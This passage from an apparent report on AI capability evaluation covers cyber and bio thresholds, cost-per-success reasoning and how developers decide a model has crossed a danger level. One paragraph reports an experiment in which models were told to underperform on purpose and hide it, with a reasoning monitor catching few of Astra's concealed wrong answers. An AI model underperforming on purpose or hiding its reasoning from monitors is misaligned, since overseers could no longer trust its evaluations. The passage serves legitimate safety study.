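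A better comparison may be possible for hacking tasks. Peters estimated most of his times himself, whereas Lyptus calibrated its estimates with ten security professionals (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Both studies used tasks from several of the same sources, including Cybench, and both tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lyptus has published its task data, so someone could refit Peters's results using Lyptus's times wherever the tasks match. Any change in the 50% point would then be due only to the human times.

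### When two bodies test the same model

Independent tests would be most useful if two evaluators estimated a model's level on the same scale, but this seldom happens. The American and British AI safety institutes worked together on a 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, but they used different sets of hacking tasks, so their results can't confirm or contradict each other as measurements of the model's level.

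A more recent case is GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a 50% point of about three hours in Lyptus's tests. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model performed strongly on individual, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer operations. It did worse when it had to coordinate work over a long period or make time-sensitive decisions. The two findings are compatible because a model can be good at three-hour tasks and still be unable to link many of them into one attack. But someone who read only Lyptus's figure would probably expect more from the model in a real operation than someone who read only Irregular's report.

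Evaluators have agreed more closely on trends and on the effects of particular choices. For example, doubling times were similar on AISI's and METR's suites. AISI and Irregular both found that recent models gain a lot from larger budgets, even though they used separate private tasks and different kinds of limit.

### What a report has to disclose

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. It notes that some organisations now do this, but not consistently. To reproduce an estimated level, another evaluator would also need to know:

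- the exact checkpoint, which safeguards were active and how many runs the model refused
- the scaffold and its version, including the prompts, the tools and any method of summarising earlier work
- how many runs each task had, and which ones the evaluator repeated
- how many runs hit a limit
- what counted as cheating, who or what looked for it, and how those runs affected the score
- who supplied the human times, and how many of them came from timing people
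- the pooling rule and the weight given to each task

Small technical details can also affect the results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of a program from the one the scoring software used. The mismatch spoiled 13 runs in which an agent had rebuilt part of its code with the wrong version.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives much of this information for its hacking tests. Beam attempted 50 tasks from Irregular, of which 14 were easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. It worked without human help or outside network access and could issue up to 1,000 commands per task. The report concludes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". It also gives the counts, so readers can see that Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy tasks and judge that conclusion for themselves.

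The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a record of every run, with the task, the result, the tokens used and any refusal or cheating. Other researchers could then apply a smaller budget, as Kassianik and colleagues did, or score the cheating differently, but they couldn't work out what the model would have done with a larger budget. Full transcripts of hacking runs would reveal the solutions to private tasks and might help attackers, so evaluators may have to share those only with other trusted testers.

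Readers also need to know who could change or block the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

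## Where on the difficulty scale the danger begins

Suppose two evaluators use identical settings and both find that the invented system has a 50% point of 2 hours. They can't tell whether the system is dangerous, because nothing so far connects hours of human work with harm. To make that connection, evaluators can ask experts how likely an attack is to succeed at each level of difficulty, look for the step that stops attackers today, or have a panel mark where danger begins on the ordered tasks. They also have to choose a success rate, which should depend on how many failures an attacker can tolerate.

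### Asking experts for the chance of harm

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave cybersecurity experts a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks an S&P 500 company. The group sends deceptive emails to get in, installs malware, and uses it to steal data or money or to demand a ransom. The experts considered only the malware step. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at that step.

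The experts then estimated the chance again for a group with full access to an AI model. They did this for five Cybench tasks in order of first solve time, each time assuming that the task was the hardest one the model could solve. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to read the description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. These are the average final estimates of the five experts who have published estimates for every task:

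| First solve time of the hardest task | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 min | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

To get a capability threshold from these estimates, someone has to choose an unacceptable probability. Suppose it is 50%, twice the figure without AI. If we interpolate between the tasks, Group A's estimates reach 50% at a task length of about 3 hours and the overall average reaches it at about 4 hours 20 minutes, while Group B's estimates never reach it. The average is a poor compromise because nobody's final estimate for the 4-hour task was between 33% and 55%.

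The groups disagreed about what solving a Cybench task shows. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves the hardest tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that the tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more tasks of this kind won't resolve the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to the real step, such as studies that compare what people can do with and without AI.

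Several models now solve most of Cybench, so the bottom row of the table is probably the relevant one for them. The groups also disagree most on that row. The sample is tiny, and some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty raised their estimates. Even so, Group A's average fell from the second task to the third. One expert explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, so a task that takes longer to solve isn't always a better sign of danger.

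The experts also interpreted "can solve" differently. Some asked whether it meant once or consistently, and whether the model got one attempt or several.

### From the hardest task to yearly damage

The same research group, at the non-profit SaferAI, has since extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose 100 groups make four attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, rising to $80 million if AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

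They first estimate each quantity without AI, from historical data and case studies. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes in these figures, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task, and repeat this for about five tasks. They also give the lowest and highest plausible values. A program draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, which gives a range of possible totals.

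With such a model, a regulator could set a limit on expected damage and work back to the hardest task a system can be allowed to solve. Aviation already has limits of this kind. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts and language models playing experts both made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The human experts' figures implied much larger increases in total risk than the models' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.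 As the tasks got harder, the human experts also disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers.

The calculation depends on which task counts as the hardest one a model can solve. In the methodology paper, this is a task that the model solves more than nine times out of ten. In the application to cyberattacks, it is the hardest task that the model completes when it gets one attempt at each. The invented system shows how much this matters if we treat the ladder's hours as first solve times and read the chance of success at the malware step from the five experts' averages:

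| Pooling rule | Hardest rung solved | Chance that the malware step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 in 10 runs | 15 min | 31% |
| One run per rung (median result) | 2 h | 35% |
| At least one success in ten runs (median result) | 8 h | at least 58% |

The system stays well below a 50% limit under the first two rules but exceeds it under the first-success rule. An evaluator therefore has to use the rule the experts had in mind when they made their estimates.

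The nine-in-ten definition also fits poorly with the model experts are to imagine, which nearly always solves the given task but mostly fails at anything harder. The invented system succeeds 90% of the time at 26-minute tasks, but its success rate doesn't drop below 50% until tasks take more than 2 hours. Real systems' success rates probably fall even more slowly as tasks get harder. Experts who imagine a sudden drop may underestimate the danger from a system that often succeeds at much harder tasks.

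### Finding the step that stops an attacker

If most attackers fail at one step, help with that step matters much more than help with the others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps and a 5% chance at the fourth. Its chance of completing the attack is 3.6%. If AI made success certain at one of the easier steps, that chance would rise only to 4.1%. If AI instead raised the chance of success at the hardest step to 50%, it would rise to 36%.

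Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how AI developers use such bottlenecks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers. In outline, a bottleneck assessment works like this:

1. Experts study past cases and identify the knowledge, technical skill or operational ability that stops a given kind of attacker.
2. Evaluators choose tasks that require the same ability and set their difficulty by comparison with people of known skill.
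3. They test the model with the tools and effort that this attacker could plausibly bring.
4. If the model falls clearly short, the developer can argue that the bottleneck remains. If the model gets past every bottleneck identified, the developer adds safeguards or simulates more of the attack.

In biology, developers may set the danger level at the performance of human experts, such as people with a PhD in virology. If novices using the model do much worse than those experts, the developer treats lack of expertise as still a barrier to causing harm. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. Trials that simulate more of an attack can help check that assumption, and where evidence is limited, developers can add a safety margin.

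Cybersecurity researchers also need a way to decide which steps count as bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Rodriguez and colleagues, who count any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's resources and then measure how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. The SaferAI group instead looks for steps with a low chance of success. It doesn't ask experts how AI affects steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, because AI could add little there.

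Suppose the hardest step of the four-step attack would take a skilled human 8 hours. The invented system succeeds at 12% of 8-hour tasks. If the group relied on it for that step, the group's chance of completing the attack would more than double, from 3.6% to 8.7%, even though the system would fail at the step most of the time. An evaluator would learn more from many 8-hour tasks that resemble this step than from a long series of unrelated tasks of rising difficulty.

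A step that stops a novice may not stop a criminal organisation or a state. CSIS makes this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that AI can't give an ordinary person enriched uranium but might help a state that already has facilities and scientists. The danger may therefore begin at a different difficulty for each kind of attacker.

The bottlenecks chosen for testing can be wrong or incomplete. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that fails a test of thinking up new biological threats may still help someone carry out an existing idea. Attackers can also combine two models that fail at different steps, and better tools may let a model pass a test next year that it fails today. Developers may therefore give their results an expiry date.

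### Panels that mark a point on the ladder

Education authorities and licensing bodies face a similar problem when they decide where a pass begins. Many use the bookmark method:

1. Test designers order the questions from easiest to hardest and print one on each page of a booklet.
2. The judges settle on a picture of the borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass.
3. Each judge goes through the booklet and places a bookmark where this candidate's chance of a correct answer falls below a set rate, often two thirds.
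4. The difficulty of the question at the bookmark gives a provisional pass mark. The judges discuss their choices and may place their bookmarks again.

An older method requires judges to estimate the borderline candidate's chance of answering each question correctly, a task some critics consider nearly impossible. The bookmark method requires only one decision from each judge for each pass mark.

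The judges need not all be subject specialists. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that Korea first used the method in 2002, to set a basic standard for third-year primary pupils, and that the reading panel included professors, teachers, administrators and parents. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* describes a panel that worked from written statements of what weak readers probably can and can't do. The set rate also varies. In the South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading SC READY standard setting report*, the panel went through a booklet of 49 questions in three rounds, using a set rate of 50%.

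The choice of rate changes what a bookmark means. In the Rasch model, a candidate who succeeds with probability *r* at a question of difficulty *b* has ability

θ = b + ln(r / (1 − r))

The logarithm is 0 at 50%, 0.69 at two thirds and 1.39 at 80%. Suppose a judge places a bookmark at the 8-hour rung of the invented ladder, where *b* is 2. If the rate is 50%, the borderline ability corresponds to a 50% point of 8 hours. That point rises to about 13 hours if the rate is two thirds, and to about 21 hours if it is 80%.

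A consistent judge given a different success rate would move the bookmark to compensate. If the borderline candidate has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task, the bookmark belongs at 8 hours for a rate of 50%, about 5 hours for two thirds and about 3 hours for 80%. One can therefore check a panel by splitting it at random, giving the halves different rates and comparing the resulting pass marks. Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues, in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, designed such an experiment with rates of 67% and 80%. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, instead varied the difficulty of the booklet, which also shouldn't affect a consistent judge's pass mark.

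Such checks are rarely published, which Clauser and colleagues find surprising. *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting* (2017) quotes a 2006 review that called supporting research scarce despite the method's popularity.

No published study appears to have used a bookmark panel to set a capability threshold for AI. The Cybench study comes closest, since its experts worked through ordered tasks and revised their estimates after discussion. But they estimated the chance of harm at every task and never marked a boundary.

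A panel for AI could use the least skilled human team that can carry out the attack today as its borderline candidate. Judges would mark the first task at which that team's chance of success drops below two thirds, and evaluators would compare that mark with the difficulty at which an AI system succeeds 67% of the time. Experts have at least worked with such teams, whereas nobody has much experience with AI systems that are only just dangerous. The panel would also have to choose a success rate before seeing any results.

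However, a system that matches the team on the ladder might work much faster than the team, or fail at a short step that any human hacker could do. The two-thirds rate comes from education, so there is no reason to think it suits an attacker.

### Letting the threat set the success rate

For an attacker who can retry freely, failures only cost money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes to measure this with the expected cost per success, which evaluators can also use to choose a token budget. If every run costs about the same, it equals

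cost per success = cost of a run / success rate

In one of Irregular's tests, which involved a misused encryption method, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder test, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. Each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965 on average. The model succeeded more often in the harder test, but each success cost over four times as much.

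Most of the money in the second test went to failed runs, because a successful run cost only $7.15 on average. Irregular let each run continue for up to 1,000 steps. If every successful run had cost $7.15 and an attacker had stopped all runs at that amount, each success would have cost about $172, including the failed runs. An attacker who chooses a better stopping point than the evaluator may therefore pay less.

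On the invented ladder, at $20 a run, a success costs an average of about $168 at 8 hours, $422 at 16 hours and $1,112 at 32 hours. To have a 95% chance of at least one success at 8 hours, the attacker needs to budget for 24 runs, or $480, if the runs are independent.

An evaluator can convert an attacker's budget into a minimum success rate. Irregular considers operations that cost $100 or even $1,000 within reach of groups with limited resources. An attacker who can spend $1,000 per success at $20 a run needs a success rate of at least 2%. On the invented ladder, the system's success rate falls to 2% at tasks that take a skilled human about 30 hours, so the system is a threat to any target that takes less time than that. If an attacker has only one try and wants a 90% chance of success, the same system is useful only for tasks of up to 26 minutes.

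Many attackers are somewhere in between, because a failure *might* expose them. Suppose each failed attempt alerts the target with probability *d*, which ends the attack, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of succeeding before discovery is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Rung | Cost per success, free retries | Success before discovery, d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
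|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | $40 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 8 h | $168 | 58% | 21% | 12% |
| 16 h | $422 | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 32 h | $1,112 | 15% | 4% | 2% |

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding before discovery when *p* is *d* / (1 + *d*). This is 9% if one failure in ten alerts the target, 33% if half do and 50% if all do. On the invented ladder, those success rates correspond to tasks of about 10 hours, 3 hours 15 minutes and 2 hours. METR's 50% point would therefore suit an attacker who has one try and accepts even odds, although METR chose it because it is easy to measure.

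Irregular makes a similar distinction between threats. Cost matters most when attackers can choose among many systems, retry without serious consequences and accept that most attempts fail. It matters less when a state-backed group attacks one particular system and a failure could alert the defenders or permanently close off the route. In that case, the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more.

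A threshold based on cost also moves when prices fall. Irregular notes that a task costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. If the $20 run on the invented ladder cost $2, an attacker with $1,000 could accept a success rate of 0.2%. If the curve continued that far, the limit would rise from 30 hours to about 150, even though the system had not changed. Irregular suggests rerunning tests periodically or publishing token counts so that readers can apply current prices.

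### When failures repeat

The figure of $168 per success at the 8-hour rung is calculated as if every run had the same 12% chance of success. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. Irregular doesn't discuss this pattern, which changes what the cost per success means.

Suppose, as before, that the system always solves 12% of 8-hour tasks and never solves the rest. An evaluator who runs each of 100 such tasks ten times spends $20,000 and gets 120 successes, at about $167 each. If every run instead had an independent 12% chance of success, the cost per success would be nearly the same, but the system would solve about 72 of the tasks at least once rather than 12. The cost per task solved would then be about $280 instead of $1,670.

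The average cost does not apply to an attacker with one fixed target, who has a 12% chance of succeeding with the first $20 and an 88% chance of never succeeding, whatever they spend. With the milder correlation of 0.5 and the beta distribution used earlier, the attacker needs about 170 runs ($3,400) for an even chance of success against one 8-hour target, compared with six runs ($120) if the runs were independent.

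For an attacker who moves to a new target after each failure, a success again costs $168 on average if the targets' weaknesses are unrelated. Irregular's argument therefore holds for the attackers it is mainly about, who spread their attempts over many systems. It is much weaker for an attacker who has to break into one particular network, even if failures there carry no penalty.

Irregular's two published figures don't have this flaw, because each comes from a single task that the model is known to solve occasionally. Fresh runs of that task should succeed at about the same rate. The flaw would appear if someone averaged over many tasks and applied the result to one target. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the cost per success for each task and the number of tasks the system never solved.

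For those unsolved tasks, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, since failure after $10,000 is stronger evidence than failure after $2. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3.7/*n*, so the lowest plausible cost per success is the total spent divided by 3.7. If many runs costing $10,000 in all produce no success, a success probably costs at least $2,700. That would put the task beyond an attacker with $1,000 to spend per success, provided the attacker's set-up is no better than the evaluator's and prices don't fall.

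## Deciding that a capability threshold has been crossed

A capability estimate comes with a range of uncertainty, but a developer has to either add the safeguards or not. For example, a hypothetical threshold might be crossed when a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 40 hours. METR's 95% interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, largely because METR's suite has few long tasks, so the model could be on either side of that threshold.

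The interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the developer can neither show that the model has crossed the 40-hour threshold nor rule it out. Showing a crossing would require the lower end to be above 40 hours, and ruling one out would require the upper end to be below 40. The same interval would show a crossing of any threshold below 8.5 hours and rule out a crossing of any threshold above 55.

The statements "we found no proof that the model reaches 40 hours" and "we cannot rule out that the model reaches 40 hours" are therefore both true. The first sounds reassuring and the second alarming, so readers need to see the interval.

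Under METR's 2024 protocol, if the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold or treats the model as above it. Rerunning the tasks until the result is favourable raises the chance that the result is due to luck, so the protocol requires a correction for stopping early.

On the invented ladder, more runs would settle whether the system has crossed a 3-hour threshold. With ten runs per rung, the interval around the 2-hour estimate reaches 3 hours 6 minutes, so we can't rule out a crossing. With a hundred, the interval would reach only about 2 hours 18 minutes. For Mythos Preview, more runs of the same tasks would help much less.

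Ruling out a capability also takes more trust in the test than confirming one. A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, however poor the set-up was, whereas a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound for this reason. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI told models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% from Astra. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it deliberately fails tests without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

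### What a false alarm and a miss cost

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If evaluators wrongly decide that a model has crossed the threshold, this disruption brings no benefit. Missing a real crossing could let someone use the model for the kinds of attack OpenAI prepares for, such as a self-spreading exploit for widely used software or a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions.

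Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability reaches 5%.

We can apply this to Mythos Preview by treating METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on about 22 hours. This is only an illustration, since a confidence interval isn't strictly a statement of probability. The curve gives about a 10% chance that the true 50% point exceeds 40 hours, so the developer should act if a miss would be more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

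The same calculation gives the central estimate at which the developer should act, for a threshold of 40 hours:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Probability that justifies action | Action level with METR's interval | Action level with an interval half as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40 h | 40 h |
| 9 times | 10% | 22 h | 29 h |
| 19 times | 5% | 18 h | 27 h |
| 99 times | 1% | 13 h | 23 h |

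Nobody can state these costs precisely, but the action level isn't very sensitive to them. Raising the cost ratio from 19 to 99 lowers the action level only from 18 hours to 13. Halving the width of the interval (on the logarithmic scale) raises the action level from 18 hours to 27, so a developer with better tests can wait longer before adding safeguards.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the response it triggers. METR suggests setting the first threshold very low and responding to a crossing with a pause and better tests, which is much less burdensome than full safeguards. In 2024 it considered a risk of catastrophic harm above 0.1% unlikely for a model that scored below 1 hour on its protocol, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. The strongest models now score far above 1 hour, so this bound can no longer be used to show that their risk is low.

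### Safety margins in compute and in months

Developers usually describe their thresholds in words. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of cyber thresholds, one level covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No task can test that directly, so Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind match each threshold to a score on a set of tasks. If the match is wrong, a model could become dangerous before it reaches that score, so the developer needs to act at a lower score, called an early-warning level.

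A margin also has to cover the progress a model makes before the next test. Developers can state the margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If each fourfold increase in effective compute doubled the time horizon, a developer planning a fourfold increase without further tests would have to start below 20 hours to stay below 40.

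Another way is to state the margin in months. Take a doubling time of four months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's 80% points. If the next test is three months away and new safeguards take another three months to build, the margin has to cover six months:

1. Six months is 1.5 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by 2^1.5, or 2.8.
2. Dividing 40 hours by 2.8 gives an action level of about 14 hours.
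3. To rule out that the model is already at 14 hours, the upper end of its interval must be below 14 hours. In METR's interval for Mythos Preview, the upper end is about 2.5 times the centre, so the central estimate must be below about 5.6 hours.

The action level for a 40-hour threshold is therefore less than 6 hours. More than half of the reduction, measured in doublings, comes from progress rather than measurement error, so faster safeguards or more frequent tests would let the developer wait longer before acting. The ladder also needs tasks near both the threshold and the action level. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at the threshold and within a margin of it.

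The action level that gives six months of margin depends on the forecast of progress. If time horizons doubled every two months, the 14-hour action level (before the allowance for measurement error) would fall to 5 hours. Shah and colleagues expect that capabilities won't jump far ahead of gradual increases in compute and research effort, but they don't assume any limit on progress per calendar month, because AI may speed up its own development. On that view, a margin measured in effective compute is safer than one measured in months.

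The right margin also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. According to METR's protocol, a developer who publishes a model's weights has to allow for further training that others may do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards later.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* that it expected rapid gains to continue. Three months later, it treated a model as High in this category for the first time.

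OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm in these ways and found that each had demanded three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests each skill separately:

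- For finding exploits, it uses professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the top tier of a ladder that once included high-school and college levels. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.
- For consistency, it uses CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in real web applications, and reports the average success rate of single attempts.
- For complete attacks, it uses simulated networks that it built itself.

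Each of the two scoring rules suits the skill it is used for. If a model gets credit for at least one success in 12 attempts, it has an even chance of credit when it succeeds on only 5.6% of runs, assuming runs are independent. That is reasonable for an exploit that someone can reuse, but it would be useless as a test of consistency.

OpenAI regards passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that fails any of them is below the threshold, but one that passes all three may still fall short, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out and applied the safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

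The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, yet it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be luck. If CVE-Bench made the difference, a few runs determined when the safeguards took effect, though results on the simulated networks may also have contributed to the decision. In either case, a model just below the threshold was probably about as dangerous as one just above it, which is a further reason to keep a margin.

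### The finding that Astra is "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra meets the threshold.

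The second claim needed evidence that the capability was present, and graded tasks could provide only part of it. OpenAI had retired two earlier benchmarks because models had saturated them. Astra then also saturated ExploitBench, scoring 100%. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves code execution. The score may also be inflated, since in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it recalled from training.

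OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. While working on it, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The more direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas or guidance. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

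These results show that Astra can develop exploits for previously unknown flaws without human help. They are weaker evidence that it meets the "many" requirement in OpenAI's definition. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its attacks worked on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the Elite category.

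The two sets of findings may differ because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, or because the two companies mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers agree little on what counts as best-practice security. The seven unsolved challenges also don't show that such targets are out of reach, since a model that could solve 40% of such targets might still fail all seven.

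OpenAI's system card doesn't set a pass mark for the cyber tests, so neither those who accept OpenAI's judgment that Astra has reached Critical nor those who dispute it can support their view by comparing its scores with a required one. The Forum says a single evaluation will rarely settle such a question, so developers should combine several kinds of evidence. It also says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

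### Published pass marks in biology

For biology, OpenAI does publish pass marks, which it calls indicative thresholds. Four tests are for the High capability level, at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The pass mark is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, except on the test of tacit knowledge, where it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

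| Test for High | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives the highest score the model could have reached on those questions. This is the right choice when arguing that a model lacks an ability, because a low score can't then be due to refusals, but a high score under this rule can't show that the ability is present. Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only because of this rule. OpenAI counts three passes out of four and treats the model "precautionarily" as High, but says laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion.

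Critical covers help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four prediction tests, which ask for the results of experiments, as indirect measures of the ability to design such threats:

| Test for Critical | Pass mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
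| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra failed all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it doesn't need to treat the model as Critical. This conclusion follows only if a model that could do the harm would pass these tests. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of the pass marks and says they were difficult to set. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

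OpenAI also ruled out High for AI self-improvement. One piece of evidence is a test in which models look for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Astra scored 78%, below the pass mark. If that means Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so this test alone rules out High only if the pass mark is above 88%.

### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

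In 2025 Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4 as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests of whether the models could help someone acquire biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards.

Anthropic now distinguishes two chemical and biological thresholds, the first of which concerns known weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the first. It also reports that Anthropic's policy now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That assessment involved judgement calls because the model saturated many of the tests.

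For some models, Anthropic relies on comparison with a model it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It can support a release if the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards the developer will reuse.

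When a developer judges a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, graded tasks only have to rank the two, so nobody needs to know where on the scale the danger begins. This takes little work and is reliable when the new model is clearly weaker. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the skill that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of Anthropic's decision to skip new threshold tests for Opus 4.8. The model had done better than Mythos on two chemical and biological tests, but Anthropic discounted those results. Anthropic had also rewritten its second threshold, which makes it harder to justify relying on earlier results.

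### Whether precaution makes the measurement idle

A critic may object that measuring is pointless if a developer treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule a crossing out. The strongest models solve nearly all the hardest tasks, so the upper end of the interval will usually lie above the threshold, and the developer will then treat the threshold as crossed.

Some of OpenAI's decisions fit this description. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series, and it is hard to see which result on the biology tests would have changed that decision. With Astra, it began tightening its controls in August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical.

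But test results determined when the precautions began. Models before GPT-5.3-Codex failed at least one of the three cyber tests, and OpenAI released them without the safeguards for High. If OpenAI had acted on suspicion alone, it could have imposed the safeguards months earlier or later. Once a model counts as High, OpenAI still has to decide whether it is Critical. The biology tests affected that decision, because Astra failed all four.

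Under METR's protocol, a developer responds to a precautionary finding by pausing and then building tests that better target the suspected danger. METR warns that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wants. It therefore recommends that independent experts, and the public where possible, examine the new tests and results.

The critic is right about any test that every new model will pass. OpenAI believes two of its four High tests in biology may have reached that point and is considering retiring them. Developers can spot such tests by writing down, before each run, which result would change their decision.
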